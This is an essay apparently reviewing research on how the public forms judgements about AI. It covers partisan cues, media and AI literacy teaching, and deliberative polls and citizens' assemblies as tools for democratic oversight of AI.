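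In a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, 15 of 18 people who wrote an essay with ChatGPT could not quote correctly from it afterwards, compared with 2 of 18 who wrote without any tools. People understandably don't remember sentences they didn't compose, and the study does not show that their memory for anything else got worse. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues also found in 2025 that, among 319 knowledge workers, those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it, but such self-reports are often a poor guide to actual skill.

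Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, but people who used it often were harder to persuade. Regular users may have learned how often it makes mistakes, or people who are hard to persuade may be more comfortable using it. Either way, how often people use AI is a poor measure of how much they rely on it to think for them.

Reliance on AI can make the public's collective judgement less reliable even if no individual's thinking gets worse. When many voters copy one source, the majority can come to depend on it, as in the jury calculations, so a mistake by a popular model could do more damage than thousands of separate mistakes.

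### When a president calls the danger a hoax

People have relied on political leaders for their opinions since long before chatbots existed. On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Less than three weeks later he announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The two do not strictly contradict each other, since a government can worry about cyberattacks without expecting extinction, but a supporter who relied on the president to judge how seriously to treat AI would have received rather different advice in September and October.

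Experiments on other issues suggest that such signals matter. In a 2019 paper, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Americans that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative alternative. Many Republicans moved in whichever direction they were told Trump favoured, especially those who knew little about politics. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand reported in 2023 that cues from Trump and Joe Biden often moved their parties' supporters more than arguments and evidence did. But the arguments had just as much effect on people who had also heard their leader take the opposite side. Partisans apparently treated the leader's view as one more piece of information. This fits Pfänder and Altay's finding that people are more sceptical of news that goes against their politics but no worse at telling whether it is true.

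The polls show that many Republicans did not adopt the view that the danger of AI is a hoax. In the AP-NORC poll that began ten days after Trump's remark, 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. In Navigator's October poll, most Republicans still wanted more regulation.

The remark may still have had an effect. The 54% might have been 60% a month earlier, and the 22-point gap between the parties on the speed of AI could have come partly from Trump or have existed long before. A person can also dismiss talk of extinction and still want regulation because of job losses or electricity bills. To isolate the effect, pollsters would need to have asked the same Republicans the same question before and after 14 September. Alternatively, an experimenter could randomly assign Trump's supporters to see the hoax remark, the task force announcement, both or neither, and then ask how dangerous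 they think AI is.

If supporters did follow Trump, that alone would not be poor judgement. Under Lupia and McCubbins's theory, voters can reasonably follow a president who shares their aims and sees intelligence they don't. A supporter might sensibly have concluded in October that the president had learned something new. It would be more worrying if supporters' estimates of the danger rose and fell with each announcement whether or not the evidence had changed, because a president could then lower the public's demand for safety rules just by giving an interview.

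## What improves public understanding and judgement?

Strengthening public judgement takes a long time. Schools, governments and researchers have mostly tried two approaches. One is to teach large numbers of people to check what they read and use AI sensibly. The other is to convene mini-publics, small groups of randomly selected citizens who deliberate together. Teaching reaches far more people, but deliberation can produce a judgement on a particular question, such as whether an agreement on military AI is strict enough.

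### Lessons in judging the news

Media literacy teaching usually improves people's judgement, at least for a while. In 2012 Se-Hoon Jeong, Hyunyi Cho and Yoori Hwang combined 51 studies of lessons on subjects such as advertising and violence, and found an average benefit of 0.37 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who took the lessons did better than about 64% of those who did not. A 2024 review by Guanxiong Huang, Wufan Jia and Wenting Yu covered 49 experiments on misinformation with 81,155 participants. Lessons improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.76 standard deviations but reduced belief in false claims by only 0.27. Many such experiments test people straight after the lesson, on material similar to what they have just practised, so the benefits in daily life are probably smaller.

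Very short lessons can work, but not for everyone. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues reported that Americans who read a list of tips from Facebook showed a 26.5% larger gap between how accurate they thought real headlines were and how accurate they thought false ones were. Among well-educated Indians who took the survey online, the gap grew by 17.5%. Some of the effect was still measurable several weeks later in the Americans, but not in the Indians. The tips had no effect on people in a largely rural part of northern India.

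Two experiments in the Indian state of Bihar suggest that longer teaching works better. Sumitra Badrinathan gave adults about an hour of training in their homes during the 2019 election campaign. The training had no effect on average, and supporters of the ruling party became worse at spotting false stories that suited their party. Badrinathan and three colleagues later worked with the state government on a four-month school course about health misinformation, which they tested on 13,500 students in 583 villages. The students became better at telling true from false and were still better four months after the course ended. They also improved on political stories, which the course did not cover, and their parents improved too. Length may not be the only reason for the difference, because teenagers learning about health probably have less party loyalty to defend than adults in an election campaign.

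#### Leaving the page

Professional fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar website by leaving it almost at once to look for information about it elsewhere. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, who call this lateral reading, watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford students compare the websites of the main American professional body for children's doctors and a small group that had broken away from it. All the fact-checkers recognised which organisation was more reliable, but only half the historians and a fifth of the students did. The others tended to stay on the page and judge it by its design and tone.

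Ordinary teachers can teach this habit. In a 2022 study, Wineburg and colleagues had teachers give six 50-minute lessons in government classes across an urban school district. The 271 students who took the lessons improved more than the 228 similar students in regular classes. A reader with this habit who saw a claim that more than 50 countries had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention could have checked the official list within a minute or two and found 21 signatories.

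Searching can also mislead people. Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who searched online to check false news stories became more likely to believe them, by 19% in one experiment. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned unreliable sites. New false stories are especially risky because people may have repeated them online before anyone has debunked them. The problem with the Shenzhen understanding is different, since even an expert searcher will find only a few officials' remarks.

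#### Inoculation

Inoculation means showing people a weak example of a manipulation technique and explaining how it works, so that they recognise it later. The social psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. The same few techniques, such as frightening language and false choices between two extremes, appear in many false stories, so inoculation does not require anyone to predict the next one.

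Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested short inoculation videos in 2022, including as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day of seeing one, viewers were about 5 percentage points better at naming the manipulation technique in a headline. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues followed people for longer in five experiments with 11,759 participants, published in 2025. The effects of texts and videos could last a month, while the effects of games seemed to fade sooner. People mainly lost the benefit because they forgot the lesson, and reminders helped restore it.

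In 2025, Almog Simchon and colleagues analysed 33 experiments and found that inoculation helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more inclined to call all news false. This counters critics' concern that inoculation games only make people more suspicious of everything. Two of the researchers helped to develop the inoculation method, so confirmation from others would be useful.

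### What AI literacy programmes teach

A programme from the European Commission and the OECD may become the most influential one in schools. Their draft framework of May 2025 lists 22 competences for primary and secondary schools, grouped under engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. For example, students should be able to judge whether to accept an AI system's output and describe how AI uses energy and natural resources.

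The OECD plans to test media and AI literacy in 2029 as part of PISA, its international assessment of 15-year-olds. Students will work in a simulated online environment with search results, social media and AI tools. This should reveal much more about their skills than asking them to rate themselves. Governments care about their PISA rankings, so the test could influence what schools teach. If the test leaves out who makes the rules for AI, schools will have one less reason to teach it.

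For adults, the EU's AI Act includes an AI literacy duty aimed at workplaces. Since February 2025, Article 4 has required organisations that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate the systems for them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and member states to encourage such training. The Act's definition of AI literacy mentions people affected by AI, but neither version of the duty requires anyone to teach them. For example, a hospital that trains nurses to use a diagnostic system would not have to teach the patients diagnosed with it.

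None of these programmes teaches much about how societies govern AI. In *AI Literacy*, Lund and Teel (2026) examined the Commission and OECD framework and three others, from UNESCO, the US Department of Labor and Penn State University. They found that all four train people to be careful consumers of AI output, but none teaches in any depth how to take part in governing AI. Lund and Teel would add lessons on how governments regulate AI, which interests shape its development, and how people can respond to a public consultation or organise at work.

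The criticism is mostly fair, though a little harsh on UNESCO, whose framework includes a unit on citizenship in the era of AI. Lund and Teel also suggest that the gap reflects AI developers' interests, because the institutions that write AI literacy curricula are typically the ones that build AI. But their own examples come from a government department, a university and international bodies, which doesn't fit that explanation. A simpler one is that ministries want school leavers to be employable, and that lessons on who should control AI are more likely to draw complaints.

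Lund and Teel do not test whether their approach works, but evidence from ordinary civics lessons is modestly encouraging. Richard Niemi and Jane Junn estimated in 1998 that civics courses raised American students' scores on a national test by about 4 percentage points. Suitable teaching material also exists, including a curriculum on AI and human rights that Daniella DiPaola and colleagues designed for American students aged about 11 to 14. In a single lesson, a teacher might ask students to find out who negotiated the Shenzhen understanding, which committee could question that person, and what their own representative has said about it.

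### Does more knowledge bring agreement or trust?

After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, radioactive rain fell on sheep farms in Cumbria, in north-west England. Government scientists said restrictions on selling the sheep would last about three weeks, but on some farms they lasted more than twenty years. The scientists had relied on research into clay soils, which bind radioactive caesium, but the soils on these upland farms were peaty. They also ignored what the farmers knew about how sheep graze. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, argued that their distrust was a reasonable response to the scientists' behaviour.

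Wynne and others used such cases to criticise what became known as the deficit model, the assumption that people distrust science or technology because they lack knowledge, and that informing them will win them over. Later surveys support the critics. Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 surveys from 40 countries in 2008 and found a correlation of only about 0.08 between knowledge of science and favourable attitudes to it. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 2017 that better-educated Americans were more politically divided over climate change and human evolution than less educated ones. On AI, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found in 2025 that people who knew less about the technology were keener to use it, partly because it seemed more magical to them.

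These findings are a serious problem for a government that funds AI literacy to make the public accept AI, but less of a problem if the aim is democratic oversight. A person who learns that nobody has published the terms of the Shenzhen understanding may trust it less, which is sensible. Better-informed citizens may also still disagree about how much risk to accept. One way to tell the purpose of a literacy programme is to ask whether its funders would still call it a success if participants ended up more opposed to AI.

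Education may not divide people over AI as it does over climate change. Drummond and Fischhoff found little sign that education divided Americans over genetically modified food or nanotechnology, which the parties had not adopted as causes. AI looks more like those topics for now, since Republicans and Democrats both mostly want more regulation of it. That could change quickly if the parties campaign against each other on AI.

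#### Who should do the checking?

Another objection is that literacy policy makes individuals responsible for problems that companies create. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of media, described media literacy in 2018 as everyone's favourite solution to the problems of regulation. A company can release a chatbot that makes mistakes, add a line telling users to check its answers, and then blame those who don't. As the debating experiments showed, a chatbot can make claims much faster than anyone can check them.

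There is some evidence that easy remedies weaken support for stronger ones. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported six experiments on climate policy. When people could also choose to enrol households in green energy plans by default, fewer supported a carbon tax. Politicians who can choose between free AI courses and a law that imposes costs on companies might react the same way.

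In the climate experiments, however, the effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the easier policy would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. So governments can probably teach AI literacy without weakening support for regulation if they are honest about the limits of literacy. Literacy may even increase that support, since people who answered all of Lundgren and Tallberg's questions about AI correctly were somewhat more likely to want rules. The EU's workplace duty also falls on the organisation that uses the AI, which seems right.

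### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think under better conditions.

1. Researchers recruit a random sample that resembles the population and ask about its opinions and knowledge. A similar control group answers the same questions but does not attend the event.
2. Advisers with different views check a briefing that gives arguments for and against each proposal.
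3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups and agree on questions for experts.
4. Experts who disagree with each other answer the questions in front of everyone.
5. After several rounds of this, participants answer the original survey again in private.

Nobody has to reach agreement. The main result is the difference between the two surveys, compared with any change in the control group.

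Meta, which sells AI glasses, commissioned a public deliberation about them in November 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reported that 319 Americans took part by video. AI software ran the discussions by managing the queue of speakers, prompting quiet participants and stepping in if anyone was uncivil.

| Participants who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Could identify a description of frontier AI (the most advanced models) | 51% | 79% |
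| Knew what an AI "hallucination" is | 38% | 55% |
| Knew how AI models learn | 40% | 47% |
| Knew what kind of data language models use | 12% | 13% |
| Wanted workplaces and schools to set their own rules for AI glasses | 63% | 80% |
| Wanted governments to decide how people use them in public | 32% | 39% |
| Wanted no rules on using them in public | 36% | 24% |
| Thought AI had a positive effect on their lives | 38% | 47% |

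People learned new terms but not much about how AI works, and none of the five knowledge questions was about who regulates it. Some of the apparent changes of opinion came from people who previously had no opinion. Support for government rules in public places rose by 7 points while "don't know" and blank answers fell by 7, and the average rating barely moved. The fall in support for having no rules is more convincing, because opposition to that idea rose by 17 points.

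We can't tell how much of this was due to the discussions. The control group answered both surveys, but the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab published a comparison of the two groups only for the survey before the event. Participants may have looked up the answers between the surveys or seen news about AI glasses. About a fifth of them thought the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence the group, although more than 90% agreed it gave everyone a chance to take part.

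Meta has sponsored such events for several years. In 2022 it consulted more than 6,000 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality. Its 2023 forum on chatbots had 1,545 participants in four countries (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum*), and around 900 people in five more countries took part in 2024 (Stanford CDDRL, *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*). In all ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, participants became more positive about AI's effect on their lives, by 1 to 12 points. However, American participants were less positive after the 2025 event (47%) than after the 2023 one (54%).

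People have also become more optimistic after learning about AI outside Meta's events. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a controlled deliberative poll by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues on AI in public services, in which support increased along with knowledge. The increase may be a sensible response to good information. It could also mean that briefings explain AI's uses more vividly than its risks, which is a good reason to let critics of the sponsor help write them.

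In another poll, held in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about jobs, housing and health care, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. In a November poll, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents at a forum with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI developer Cohere. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to those if the agent had to ask for approval before the final step.

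The companies praised the forum and plan to repeat it, but what they did with the results is unclear. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* presents the findings but names no product or policy that Meta changed because of them.

### How a citizens' assembly works

Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, members of a citizens' assembly write recommendations together, which takes more time and compromise. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes each step of a recent assembly in French-speaking Switzerland. The center, which is part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva.

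The organisers wrote to 7,000 people whom the Swiss statistical office had picked at random. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing to give up four days. A weighted lottery then chose 40 of the volunteers, giving better odds to groups underrepresented among them. This partly corrected the overrepresentation of graduates, who made up 44% of those who answered, 49% of the volunteers and 38% of the assembly. The lottery balanced members by age, sex, education and politics, but not by interest in public affairs, and those chosen were regular voters.

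The assembly met over two weekends in November 2025. Members learned about AI and agreed on rules for their discussions, then chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, labels for work made by humans and help for people changing careers. They deliberated without AI and summed up their view of it as "good servant, bad master". The university that convened the assembly has no power to adopt the proposals, so members could only publish them and hope politicians would take an interest.

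A newer assembly in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, had a closer link to a decision-maker, because the county wanted advice on how its own offices should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an announcement of an event held on 2 November 2026, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends, considered more than 50 recommendations and approved 35 with strong consensus. They worked 1,000 hours in total, an average of about 25 hours each. The county government can carry out many such recommendations itself, so it will be fairly easy to check in a year or two whether it has.

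National governments have been slower. An Irish parliamentary committee's first interim report made 85 recommendations, including a citizens' assembly on AI (Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*). The committee repeated the idea in June 2026, when its vice-chair urged the government to act (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). According to Reber's *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2025), senior US officials under both Trump and Biden have shown little interest in what such assemblies propose.

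Even a president's promise may not stop a government from weakening citizens' proposals. In 2019 Emmanuel Macron asked 150 randomly selected French citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and promised to submit their proposals "without a filter" to parliament, a referendum or direct regulation. The citizens made 149 proposals. The government's 2021 climate law drew on them but weakened several of the most important (Ter-Minassian, 2025, *Democratizing AI Governance*). A government may have good reasons to reject a citizens' proposal, but Macron's promise had suggested that the government would not make that decision.

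### How much power does the process have?

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, for describing how much power an authority has handed over. The authority can be a company or a government. The table's example is a company's rules on how its AI may try to persuade people.

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
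|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules alone |
| L1 | Informs | A citizens' panel gives recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies | The panel writes rules that take effect unless the company changes or vetoes them by a procedure set in advance |
| L3 | Binds | The company must adopt the panel's rules if they are feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically | A binding panel meets whenever a set condition occurs, such as the launch of a new model |
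| L5 | Governs itself | Public bodies with checks on one another also decide when and how to hold panels |

Meta's forums are at L1. A 2023 exercise in which Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans what principles its AI should follow is arguably at L1 too. Anthropic trained a research model on those principles and later used one of them in a model it released. The French convention was also at L1 in practice, although Macron's promise sounded like a higher level.

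A high level does not make a process democratic. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, which puts it at L4 for those decisions, but its members are appointed experts who do not represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also ask how good the process is, whether the authority can bind itself, and whether the public knows what is happening and accepts it. An authority that jumped to L3 with badly informed participants would be bound to a poor decision.

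The scale is less informative about who chooses the question, which can matter more than who answers it. A company could give a panel binding power over its chatbot's tone of voice and reach L3 without giving up anything important. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* argues that AI companies generally set the agenda for their experiments, often leaving out key questions, and treat the results as advice. On this view, such exercises may be useful practice, but they can't amount to oversight of the companies that commission them.

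An August 2026 forum post, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, argues that citizens' assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk a society should bear, but not to diagnosing a technical incident. For example, an assembly could sensibly decide whether an officer who approves 200 targets in ten minutes is "involved" enough, though it could not find out whether officers were really working that way.

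### Can forty people speak for everyone?

Suppose that 60% of a country supports an AI treaty, but a mini-public studies it for four weekends and ends up 60% against. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that the government should not reject the treaty just because the mini-public opposes it. The participants resembled the public at the start, but they have since changed their minds because of things that the rest of the public hasn't learned. If the government follows them, most people will have to obey a decision that they disagree with, made by strangers whom they did not choose and can't remove. Lafont calls this blind deference and thinks it is incompatible with self-government, because people govern themselves only if they can be persuaded that the laws they live under are reasonable.

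Defenders of mini-publics reply that citizens already defer to members of parliament, most of whom they did not vote for. Hélène Landemore argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that a lottery is at least as fair as an election, because everyone has the same chance of being chosen. But even if French-speaking Switzerland, with about two million people, held an assembly of 40 every year for 50 years, only one resident in a thousand would ever serve. Voters can also remove a member of parliament who ignores them, but they have no such power over members of a mini-public, which disbands when its work is done.

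People who have never studied a treaty can still judge whether to defer to those who have. They can ask who picked the participants, which experts spoke and whether the treaty's supporters thought the process was fair. They should ask much the same questions about an AI evaluator such as METR.

The public can also keep the final decision. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country lift its constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the following year. Lafont accepts this use of mini-publics. She thinks they can help start a public debate, or give a majority reason to reconsider, as long as they do not replace the debate. Her objection therefore applies mainly to processes at L3 and above. This leaves reformers with an awkward choice, because companies and governments can easily ignore processes at L1.

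#### What non-participants make of it

Oregon has tested whether voters learn from a mini-public they didn't take part in. From 2010 the state convened panels of about two dozen voters to study a ballot measure for several days. Each panel wrote a one-page statement of the key facts and the best arguments on both sides, which the state printed in the guide it posts to every voting household. Kristinn Már and John Gastil reported in 2020 that reading these statements improved voters' knowledge, even when the facts went against their political leanings.

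In 2010 an Oregon panel voted 21 to 3 against a ballot measure for longer prison sentences. In an experiment, voters who read the panel's statement became much less likely to support the measure, but it still passed with 57% of the vote. The panel's advice worked as a shortcut for voters who received it, but many Oregonians had not heard of the panel.

Whether people trust a mini-public seems to depend on who is in it and what happens afterwards. James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien found in Northern Ireland that people were more willing to accept a mini-public's decisions if they thought the participants were like themselves. This gives some support to critics of Lafont, though feeling similar to someone is not the same as knowing their reasons. Van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere reported in 2023, from an experiment in Belgium, that holding a mini-public could reduce support for the political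 system if politicians then ignored its advice, so a government that doesn't intend to consider the advice might do less damage by not holding one.

### A course for millions or an assembly of a hundred

More than a million people have signed up for *Elements of AI*, a free online course that the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched in 2018. By contrast, Britain's national climate assembly in 2020 had 108 members and cost about £520,000, or roughly £4,800 per member. The French climate convention cost about €5.4 million, or €36,000 per member.

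Roozenbeek and colleagues paid as little as five cents, or about 4 pence, each time someone watched one of their videos on YouTube. At that price, the budget of the British assembly would pay for 13 million views. If each view had the same effect as in their experiment, about 650,000 more people would recognise a manipulation technique the next day. Most would need a reminder within a month or so, and none would know more about AI agreements. Unlike any number of video views, the assembly produces a considered judgement on a specific policy by people with no career at stake.

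An assembly also costs much less than telling everyone about it. Britain has around 28 million households, so posting each a one-page summary at 30 pence a copy would cost about £8 million, or 16 times as much as the assembly. Oregon avoided most of this expense by using a guide it was sending out anyway. A government that cannot afford the postage could still give the summary to schools, where students might learn about an agreement and how to judge it in the same lesson.

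AI may allow far more people to deliberate. Fishkin and Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that a whole country should meet in small groups shortly before each national election, which would need a huge number of moderators. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether software could moderate as well as people do.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes a more ambitious, worldwide plan. ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI, and draft a set of principles within months. People would then discuss the draft with each other online. Local and national assemblies would follow, and finally a global assembly that could rewrite all the principles. Landemore wants to start with chatbots because they are the only fast option, but accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy,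 since AI models hold unusual values and a few companies control them.
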